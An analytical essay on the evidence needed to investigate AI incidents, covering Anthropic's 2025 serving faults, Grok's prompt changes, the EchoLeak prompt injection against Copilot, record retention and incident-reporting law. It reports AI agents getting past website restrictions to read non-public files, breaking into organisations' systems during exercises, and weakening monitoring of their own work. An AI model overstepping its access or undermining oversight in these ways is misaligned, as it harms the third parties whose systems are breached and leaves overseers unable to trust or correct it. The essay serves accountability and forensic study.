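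The token-selection fault was particularly hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether debugging tools were on, so engineers could make the fault disappear by switching on the tools to investigate it.

If the purchasing assistant had been running on Sonnet 4 on 31 August and had swapped two digits in an account number, the operator could have kept a perfect transcript, with a sound context and a wrong payment request. The trace would probably have named Sonnet 4 whichever server answered, because the customer had requested that model. A month later, 50 replays on repaired servers might all have succeeded. The operator would have concluded that the model made a one-off error, with no record that could show whether a routing mistake at the provider had caused it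 instead.

A routing mistake also doesn't fully fit either of the other two explanations. Nobody had planted anything in the context. The mistake is closest to a failure of organisational control, since Anthropic admits that its checks fell short of its own standard. But they fell short because they weren't sensitive enough, and the company doesn't report that anybody skipped a review or ignored a rule.

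### Privacy controls and the missing conversations

Anthropic says its privacy and security controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says this protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults.

This is good evidence that restricting access for privacy can slow an investigation, but Anthropic describes its reliance on noisy evaluations as the more fundamental problem. The company doesn't estimate how many days the restrictions added to the investigation.

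Engineers could also have found some of these faults without reading anyone's conversations. A service that handles a million requests a day and traces 1% of them keeps 10,000 traces a day. If each trace recorded the length of the request and the type of server that answered it, about 80 of them, at the initial error rate, would show a request of ordinary length on a server intended for very long ones. That would be suspicious whatever the user had asked. Similarly, a program could count Thai characters in answers to English questions and report only the total. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

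The token-selection fault would have been harder to catch this way, since a slightly worse answer has no obvious marker. Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the bug on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Because the program isolated the faulty operation, it was more convincing evidence of the cause than a collection of bad answers could have been.

Anthropic doesn't name the record that first pointed its engineers to the cause of the routing fault. It credits users' examples and descriptions with helping to isolate the problems. It also says it lacked a clear way to connect online complaints to each recent change, and it was slow to compare those complaints with its deployment history.

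Anthropic's public statements became more detailed over time, and in one respect less certain. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the explanation from early September, in which Anthropic said the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a growing impact from 29 August. The peak of 16% appeared only in the postmortem. The early September statement also listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the token-selection fault, and on 12 September *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), the company's public page for the incident, added Opus 3 to that list. By 17 September Anthropic said only that the fault could have affected Sonnet 4, because it had been unable to reproduce the bug on that model.

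Anthropic had fixed two other faults in Sonnet 4 in early September, so an improvement after reversing the change would not have shown which fix was responsible.

### Grok's unauthorised prompt change

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, CNBC reproduced the behaviour, which made a one-off error unlikely.

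Grok gave two of the first explanations, and they contradicted each other. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no. *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* quotes another reply, in which Grok claimed its creators had instructed it to address the topic. The second answer turned out to be closer to the company's account, but nobody could have known that from the answers alone.

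xAI published its explanation late on 15 May. It said that at about 3:15 am Pacific time on the 14th, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. Whoever made it had got around the existing review process. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee.

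By this account, the case was a failure of organisational control, and the deciding record was the prompt's change history. But xAI did not publish the wording of the change, name the person responsible or explain how that person had avoided the review. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and according to The Decoder (2025), xAI did not clarify whether the same change had caused this.

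xAI's admission that its review had failed is more believable because it embarrasses the company. But blaming an unnamed individual is convenient, because it draws attention away from the company's leaders and how they trained the model. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said then that an employee had changed the prompt without approval.

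The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. IT-Online quotes the company's promise that the public could review and comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". Publishing every change would have given outsiders something close to a configuration history.

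### The July posts and the published prompts

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". By then, people outside xAI could examine Grok's published prompt. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that morning that xAI had changed the prompt to tell Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased. Another line allowed "politically incorrect" claims, and xAI removed it the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That line therefore seemed to have caused the posts.

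Musk gave a different explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That could explain its replies to users who had deliberately provoked it, but Grok made some of the Nazi references without being asked to.

xAI's full account followed late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. According to xAI, an update to code outside the model, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back a set of old instructions. The company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. It then ran "ablations", or removal tests, to find which lines were responsible, and named three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last told it to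 reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

This explanation combines a changed instruction with the content Grok read. Under the old instructions, Grok copied the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones. An investigator with only the model's replies would have missed both parts, and one with only the code change would not have known why some threads went so badly wrong.

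Outsiders could check only part of xAI's account. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and didn't find it. The public record was therefore missing a line that xAI itself blamed. This doesn't refute the company's account, because the instructions might have come in through other code and never been in the published file. Willison also pointed out that xAI updated the public files by hand, so nothing guaranteed that they matched what Grok was using.

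| xAI's claim | What outsiders could check | What only xAI's records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the prompt without authorisation on 14 May | Many public replies showed the behaviour, and CNBC reproduced it | The wording of the change, who made it and how it avoided review |
| A code update brought back old instructions on 7 July | The time of the public posts, and the absence of at least one blamed line from the published prompts | The update itself, its approval and the full instructions Grok received |
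| Three lines caused the July posts | Anyone with access to the same model could add the lines and test their effect | The results of xAI's tests, and whether the lines were in the context that night |

An outside test of the three lines could show that they were capable of causing the posts, but not that Grok had received them. xAI didn't publish how many replays it ran or how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. Readers also can't rule out that the published "politically incorrect" line contributed, since Grok may have received both sets of instructions together.

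The public could have obtained prompts by asking Grok for them, but this is unreliable too, because the model may repeat a prompt it has just read elsewhere. Willison noted that Grok 4 Heavy might have been searching the web and returning the prompt of the regular Grok 4.

xAI's account also leaves questions about its controls. The company had promised in May that nobody would be able to change the prompt without a review, yet two months later old instructions reached the model through a software update. The new check may have covered the prompt file but not the code that assembled the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 pm Pacific time. At least three hours therefore passed between the morning when staff first noticed the replies and the moment they disabled the bot. xAI doesn't explain who could have stopped it sooner.

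A related fault in the newer Grok 4 was easier for outsiders to follow. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quotes the company's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The deciding evidence was the content the model had read, which anyone could look at by repeating the question and checking the search results. xAI also published its change to the prompt.

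The posts from 8 July had become a popular joke, and Grok 4, a later model, treated the joke as information about itself when asked its surname. No one had to attack the model to get this answer. An investigator with only the transcript of that answer could easily have blamed Grok 4 for inventing the name.

### What it would take to reveal EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw described earlier that let an outside email steer Microsoft 365 Copilot into revealing private data, is a disclosed vulnerability with no known victims. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

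The researchers demonstrated the flaw by devising an attack, so there was no symptom to explain. They attributed it to design weaknesses typical of assistants that retrieve documents. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public vulnerability list, classifies it as an injection flaw, in which software fails to neutralise harmful elements before passing text on. Neither description explains why the model followed the instructions in the email. Ezell and colleagues found that explaining this would have required records that Microsoft did not publish.

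A real attack of this kind would look normal in an ordinary trace. An employee asks Copilot a harmless question. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with other material, follows the hidden instructions, and produces an answer that carries private data out of the company. Every step succeeds, so a rule that selects traces with errors would miss this one, as in the invoice case.

To reveal the attack afterwards, an investigator would need four things:

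- the email as Copilot received it, including any text that the employee couldn't see
- the list of everything else that Copilot retrieved for the same question
- the full answer, including any links or image addresses in it
- a record of where the data went, from the employee's browser or the company's network

These records would also need identifiers that link them. Otherwise, the investigator might have a suspicious email and a suspicious network request but no proof that one led to the other.

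According to Microsoft's current documentation, each record in Copilot's audit log lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to answer a question, with their identifiers. OpenTelemetry's default settings record less. A company that learned of a malicious email could search for its identifier and find the conversations in which Copilot had read it. The log also records the name and version of the model, and whether Copilot searched the web.

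For each resource, the log records whether Microsoft's software detected an injection attack. This helps with attacks that the detector recognises, but an attack like EchoLeak succeeds only if it gets past the defences. If the detector misses the email carrying the attack, the log will show that no attack was detected, which doesn't establish that the email was safe.

The documented message field contains identifiers and flags, not the text of the question or the answer. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025) describes the same limitation in a table that security teams search for suspicious activity. The table records the time, user, application and type of action. To read the conversation, an investigator has to open another Microsoft tool, which shows prompts and responses only if the company has the right permissions and policies. A security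 team could therefore discover that Copilot had read the attacker's email but be unable to see what it did next.

*Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database describes a 2025 report of gaps in Copilot's audit log. The fault was repaired that August, but for earlier dates the lack of a log entry is only weak evidence that Copilot didn't open a file.

Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's assurance that nobody exploited EchoLeak to access user data, which is harder to judge than the flaw itself. The vulnerability entry describes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so the flawed software ran on Microsoft's servers, where customers couldn't inspect it. A customer could have searched its own mailboxes for emails like the researchers' example, but only Microsoft could look for the attack across all its customers. How much it could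 find would depend on the records it had kept from the months before the repair.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw of the same general kind as EchoLeak. An attacker could use injected commands to obtain information from Copilot over a network.

### Where the deciding evidence was

Transcripts revealed the bad behaviour in the Claude and Grok cases, but they rarely established its cause.

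| Case | Transcripts | Content the model read | Records of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025 | Showed that some answers were bad | No known role | Linked the bad answers to recent changes, with tests to confirm some of the links |
| Grok, May 2025 | Public replies showed the behaviour | No known role | Established the cause, according to xAI |
| Grok, July 2025 | Public replies showed the behaviour | Earlier posts shaped the replies | Showed how the old instructions came back, according to xAI |
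| Grok 4's surname | Showed the wrong name | Established where the name came from | Showed how xAI responded |
| EchoLeak | Would show what leaked in a real attack | Would show the planted instructions | Might show why the defences failed |

Grok's case was unusual because many of the transcripts were public from the start. Thousands of people could see the replies on X, so xAI couldn't plausibly deny them. Most operators' transcripts are private, and a user who complains may have only a screenshot.

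The relevant changes included edits to load-balancing settings, token-selection code, a system prompt, and the software that assembled the prompt. Several of these would not appear in a list of model versions, so a company could truthfully say that it had not updated the model even though a change to the service had altered its answers.

But a change record can only suggest a cause. If a company makes 40 changes a day, at least one will probably come shortly before any given incident. Anthropic's engineers needed a program that reproduced the token-selection bug, and xAI's engineers needed to test removing instructions to find the harmful ones. These tests were possible because both companies could still run the models and knew what had changed.

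Datadog, a monitoring company, found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, had failed to log some administrative actions affecting agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four types of event were again sometimes missing. If somebody had weakened an agent's login requirements during the first gap, an investigator might have found no record of it and wrongly concluded that the controls were not at fault.

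### Which incidents companies explain

Companies choose which incidents to explain, and a faulty software change is comparatively easy to explain. The company can date it, reverse it and present the problem as solved. Such a change also tends to affect many people at once, which puts pressure on the company to respond. These cases are therefore weak evidence that most AI failures come from software changes.

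Anthropic says it doesn't usually publish so much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of the faults justified it. Engadget called xAI's July apology rare. Other incidents have received much less explanation. In March 2026, X was investigating new racist posts by Grok, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). In August 2026, Grok sent users gibberish, which xAI acknowledged as a temporary bug, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026). That description doesn't identify the cause, and could apply to any of Anthropic's three faults.

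A one-off model error is among the incidents least likely to get a public explanation. If a model swaps two digits in one customer's payment, the provider has no faulty change to announce and few users are asking what happened. The customer may never learn whether the error came from the model, the provider's servers or the customer's own software.

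## What is kept in practice, for how long and under which rules

A customer who wants to trace a swapped digit to its source has to ask before the records expire, and in the invoice case there is little time. The assistant saved the planted document nine days before the payment, and the supplier complained three weeks after the payment, when the record of the memory write was 30 days old. For ordinary business use, the large model providers rarely keep text much longer than that unless the customer chooses a feature that stores it.

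### How long the model providers keep text

Companies usually reach a model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) offered by the model's developer or a cloud provider. The table gives the retention periods in autumn 2026, according to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the help article *How long do you store my organization's data?* and AWS's *Data retention*.

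| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most text requests | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Response data that the customer can use again | At least 30 days, unless the developer switches this off |
| OpenAI, agents and conversations | Stored threads and their contents | Until the customer deletes them |
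| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, Managed Agents | Full session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic, text that its safety software flags | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Only prompts that its safety software flags | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, recent OpenAI models and Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
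| AWS, Claude Fable models | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – |

Anthropic keeps no conversation text from its other models by default, according to its developer documentation, but the help article gives a limit of 30 days. Both could be accurate if Anthropic deletes most text well before the limit. Either way, an operator can't count on Anthropic having a copy.

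Most of the retention periods are upper limits. AWS warns that some models may retain text for safety review even when a customer has switched off storage, and the customer can't retrieve that text. Customers also can't always get a longer record, because with some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing even if the customer's settings permit retention.

The two-year period for flagged text would probably not help with the invoice, because Anthropic's safety software is meant to detect customers who misuse the model. A clerk's request for a routine payment looks innocent, and the planted note might too.

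### What "zero data retention" leaves behind

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI has to approve each customer, and then ignores any request from the customer's software to store a response. Anthropic also arranges it customer by customer. On Google's cloud, customers have to change several settings themselves, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

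Even under a zero data retention agreement, features that can't work without storage still store data, and agents depend on several of them. OpenAI's conversation and agent interfaces keep their contents until the customer deletes them, as do Anthropic's Managed Agents. Anthropic doesn't block customers with zero-retention agreements from using such features, so a developer can create a stored transcript without intending to. When a company has zero data retention, an investigator should ask which features its agent used before giving up on the provider's records.

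Both companies also make exceptions for safety. Anthropic may hold flagged text for up to two years regardless of the agreement, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular models, after written notice, if it needs the text to investigate or prevent severe risks.

These agreements came under pressure in 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days of retention compulsory starting with Claude Fable 5. The reason, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that a sophisticated attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Many customers in regulated industries found retention difficult to accept. Anthropic then designed a system in which the logs stay in cloud storage that the customer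 controls. Software checks a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer's own staff.

OpenAI announced a similar design in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI receives a signal giving the kind and severity of risk, but its staff don't see the text even when the software flags it. The customer can choose to share more.

These designs are better for investigators than a provider that stores nothing, because a transcript exists somewhere. But as with sealed originals, the company whose controls may have failed also holds the keys. If that company ignored an alert about a payment, the provider may know only that it sent one.

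### Records split between companies

A provider has only part of the record, even if it cooperates. When an agent built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's services uses an outside tool, the tool operator's retention policy applies to the data sent to that tool. Anthropic's memory tool stores its notes with the customer, so the planted document would be in the purchasing company's storage. Programs that an agent runs on OpenAI's servers write their files in temporary containers, and OpenAI deletes the files when the container expires.

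In the invoice case, the model provider might keep the text of the payment request for 30 days, while the bank will keep its record of the transfer for years. The company decides how long to keep the memory store, the approval records and the configuration history, and can easily end up with a different period for each. An investigation that needs all of these records has to start before the first of them expires.

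Many companies don't know which agents they have, and a company is unlikely to have kept the traces of an agent it didn't know about. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by ArmorCode, a security software company, in which 86% claimed a complete inventory of their AI and 59% acknowledged that ungoverned AI was already running in their organisation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% gave both answers. Another security company, Proofpoint, found that 87% of organisations had AI assistants in use beyond the pilot stage but only 63% reported security controls for AI. Both companies sell products for these problems, and none of these figures measures logging directly.

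### Incidents that surfaced months later

AI companies' reviews in 2026 show that the relevant records can be months old. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its past evaluations for similar cases. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline test environment to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the oldest records were at least three months old.

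According to Cross, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs to find the three incidents. If each incident appeared in only one run, a random 1% sample would have had about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. The company found them because it had kept the runs and had a reason to review them after someone else's incident.

On 18 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicines got past the restrictions on a Medicare statistics website run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. The agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery of the access to 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and its notice to Services Australia to 10 September. OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox. If logs of the access had been kept for only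 30 days, they would have expired more than three weeks before OpenAI discovered it.

OpenAI took longer to discover a second case. Agents accessed historical bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, and OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, at least 91 days later, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). If the website's operator deleted its server logs after 90 days, it would have had no record of the access left to check OpenAI's warning against.

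Without its own logs, the victim has to rely on the word of the company whose agent broke in. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has since apologised for notifying the Australian government so late. An earlier warning would have saved more evidence.

Outsiders sometimes find evidence that nobody meant to keep. Fortune (2026) describes researchers who traced OpenAI's agents through the edit history of a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents had left links to help one another between May and July. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. The requested addresses helped the researchers because they contained the agents' database queries, but they also exposed one user's access key to anyone who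 viewed the page.

### The cost of reading 50 petabytes

OpenAI is still reviewing its old records. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the company said in a blog post that they total around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), and it expects the review to take months. The Guardian reported on 3 October that the work costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day. Both figures come from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked them.

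Storing 50 petabytes of traces costs about $1 million a month, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Reviewing them costs about $15 million a month at the reported rate, so an operator that deletes old traces will save much less than it would pay to review them.

CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%* reports that OpenAI's internal log platform processes more than nine petabytes a day, so 50 petabytes is less than six days of logs. Most of those logs are probably routine server messages. The material under review must be a selection of records, and outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI chose them well.

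OpenAI uses AI to scan the records for cases where its models changed websites or obtained login credentials, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The scan looks for known signs, as did the search that at first missed most of the relevant transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry. By early October OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations, though it had not necessarily confirmed a break-in at each one.

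Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune in August that he was "not really sure" why a leading laboratory wouldn't monitor its agents' logs constantly. Checking runs as they finish uses computing power, as searching them later does, but it spreads the expense over the year and finds incidents while the victims still have logs. A later search would still be needed for behaviour that nobody knew to look for at the time.

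Agents themselves may also damage the evidence. OpenAI described in October how some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. METR argued on 6 October that companies should protect agent-monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

### Six months under the EU AI Act

Few laws require companies to keep a record of what their AI systems did. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but its logging rules cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. They probably would not cover a purchasing assistant that pays suppliers.

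The Act distinguishes the provider of a system, which develops it and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. A provider in this sense is often not the company that trained the underlying model. Four provisions matter most to an investigator:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates.
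- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** gives the deployer the same duty.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

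Six months would have been long enough for the Australian cases and for Anthropic's. But Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. Suppose a bank uses a vendor's agent to assess loans, the vendor calls a model under a zero-retention agreement, and the agent looks up applicants through an outside tool. The vendor and the bank must each keep the logs they hold. The tool's operator has no duty under either article unless it also counts as a provider or deployer. The text sent to the model is lost unless the vendor or the bank recorded it.

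Article 12 also leaves open how much to record. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a loan agent, a company could argue that timestamps, model versions and decisions are enough. With only those records, the company might meet the six-month rule but be unable to tell a model error from a planted instruction.

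To preserve evidence, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, the provider would have to inform them before wiping a loan agent's memory to see whether its decisions improve. The rule refers to investigations, so it is less clear whether it covers an urgent repair.

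Repairs can remove evidence from a system, as when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and cleared the agents' message board. The rule in Article 73 probably wouldn't have applied, because it concerns systems already on the market and this one was internal. A sensible version of the rule would let engineers shut down a dangerous system at once but require them to copy its state before repairing it.

None of this is fully in effect yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Article 73 depends on the same classification of systems, so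 it will probably have little practical effect on these systems before those dates.

### When the law also requires deletion

A log of an agent's work usually contains personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the keeping of such data. Article 5 allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances.

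The AI Act doesn't fully resolve the conflict between keeping logs and erasing personal data. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR sets no fixed retention period. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or for legal claims. A deployer of a high-risk system could therefore rely on Article 26(6) to keep its event log for six months. It would find it harder to justify keeping every retrieved email in full for five years in case of some future incident.

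The purchasing company is in a weaker position, since no logging duty under the AI Act covers its assistant. It has to give its own reason for keeping personal data, such as preventing fraud, and choose a retention period that fits that reason. An investigator can help by saying which data the reason covers. The fraud in the invoice case came to light after 30 days, so a company could defend keeping payment runs for several months, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify keeping the runs of an assistant that only drafts newsletters.

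Keeping different records for different periods reduces the conflict. A company might keep encrypted transcripts for six months and event logs with keyed hashes for a year. It might keep configuration and approval records for years, because they contain little personal data. If an incident occurred, the company would stop deleting records, but only for the relevant runs. It can do that only after somebody notices the incident, so even the shortest period has to be longer than the usual delay before discovery.

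### Incident reports in California and New York

American states have concentrated on the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

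The definition is narrow. It includes death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The access to the Medicare website injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California, not to Services Australia.

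The report itself is short. It has to contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require developers to attach transcripts or to keep the traces behind the report, but it does require a developer that redacts the safety documents it has to publish to keep the unredacted information for five years.

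New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It cuts the reporting period to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep the details of their safety tests for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards. The state later rewrote much of the law to resemble California's.

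A 72-hour limit forces a company to report an incident before it understands the cause. This helps preserve evidence, because most logs kept for 30 days still exist when the authorities hear of the incident, provided the company discovered it quickly. However, both states' limits start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they never start for incidents that a company misses because it doesn't search its old logs.

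State officials can also go beyond these laws and ask a company directly for its records, as several did after the Hugging Face attack. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, covers all materials about the pre-release model involved, any internal review of the intrusion, every use of ExploitGym to evaluate a model or agent, and any earlier incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a computer system. These records might explain why staff let the 27 June run continue.

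### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

A court can override a company's deletion schedule, as happened to OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times* and other publishers. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and worried that users' deleted chats might contain evidence of this. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

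OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. The company normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely. Customers with zero data retention weren't affected, because OpenAI had no logs of their chats. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

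The two sides then fought over how much of the archive the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a de-identified sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only those that appeared relevant. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges considered the privacy risk acceptable because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could read the sample.

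The publishers had good reason to want the whole sample, because they needed to estimate a rate. A set chosen by search terms can't supply one because it leaves out copied passages the search didn't anticipate. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 examples. De-identification does little harm to this evidence because it leaves the copied text in place.

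The same sample would be much less useful to an incident investigator. If the archive held 20 billion conversations, any particular one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. The preservation order would be more useful, because it stops deletion before anybody knows which conversation matters. It also intrudes more on privacy, because it covers everybody's conversations. In a case like the wrong payment, an order that named one customer's account or one agent's runs would provide most of the same benefit.

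### METR's proposal for investigators' access

After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR wants for them:

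- the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts or environments, to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- the ability to run AI classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar behaviour occurred in training

METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to study how they influence the behaviour. With this access, investigators could test possible causes that Wijk and colleagues had to leave unresolved in August.

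Time and money are serious objections, though more for some items than for others. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI analysts cost about $400,000 in the Hugging Face inquiry, less than OpenAI now reportedly spends in a day on its own review. Retraining a large model without part of its data could cost far more, so investigators would have to reserve retraining for small models or exceptional cases. METR's answer is to publish narrower findings first, so that outsiders would also learn sooner whether their own logs are worth saving.

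Companies also have legitimate secrets. Training data can reveal methods that competitors would copy, transcripts can contain customers' text, and a detailed account of an attack can help others repeat it. Investigators could address much of this concern by working on the company's own computers and taking away only counts and agreed excerpts. The company would then control what the public sees, as OpenAI did in August. That control would be easier to accept if an outside body could read the unredacted version and say whether anything the company removed would change the conclusions.

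The hardest objection to answer is that outside access may discourage companies from disclosing anything. Anthropic searched 141,006 old runs and published what it found. If every such disclosure led outsiders to spend months interviewing staff and examining training data, the next company might prefer not to search. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry about their own report.

Compulsory reporting only partly solves this, because a company can't report what it hasn't looked for. The law could also reduce the legal risk of looking. In the United States, for example, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so an airline can cooperate with the Board without its reports being used against the airline in such a case. A similar rule for AI incidents would remove one reason for companies to leave old logs unread, although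 they would still face bad publicity.

METR's list is strongest on the model's behaviour. It also includes the question of which safeguards were active during the incident. Staff interviews would help to answer this, but people forget, and an engineer who changed an approval setting may not want to discuss it. Investigators would therefore also need the records of changes, approvals and alerts. The objections about cost and confidentiality hardly apply to these records, because they are small and contain little personal data.
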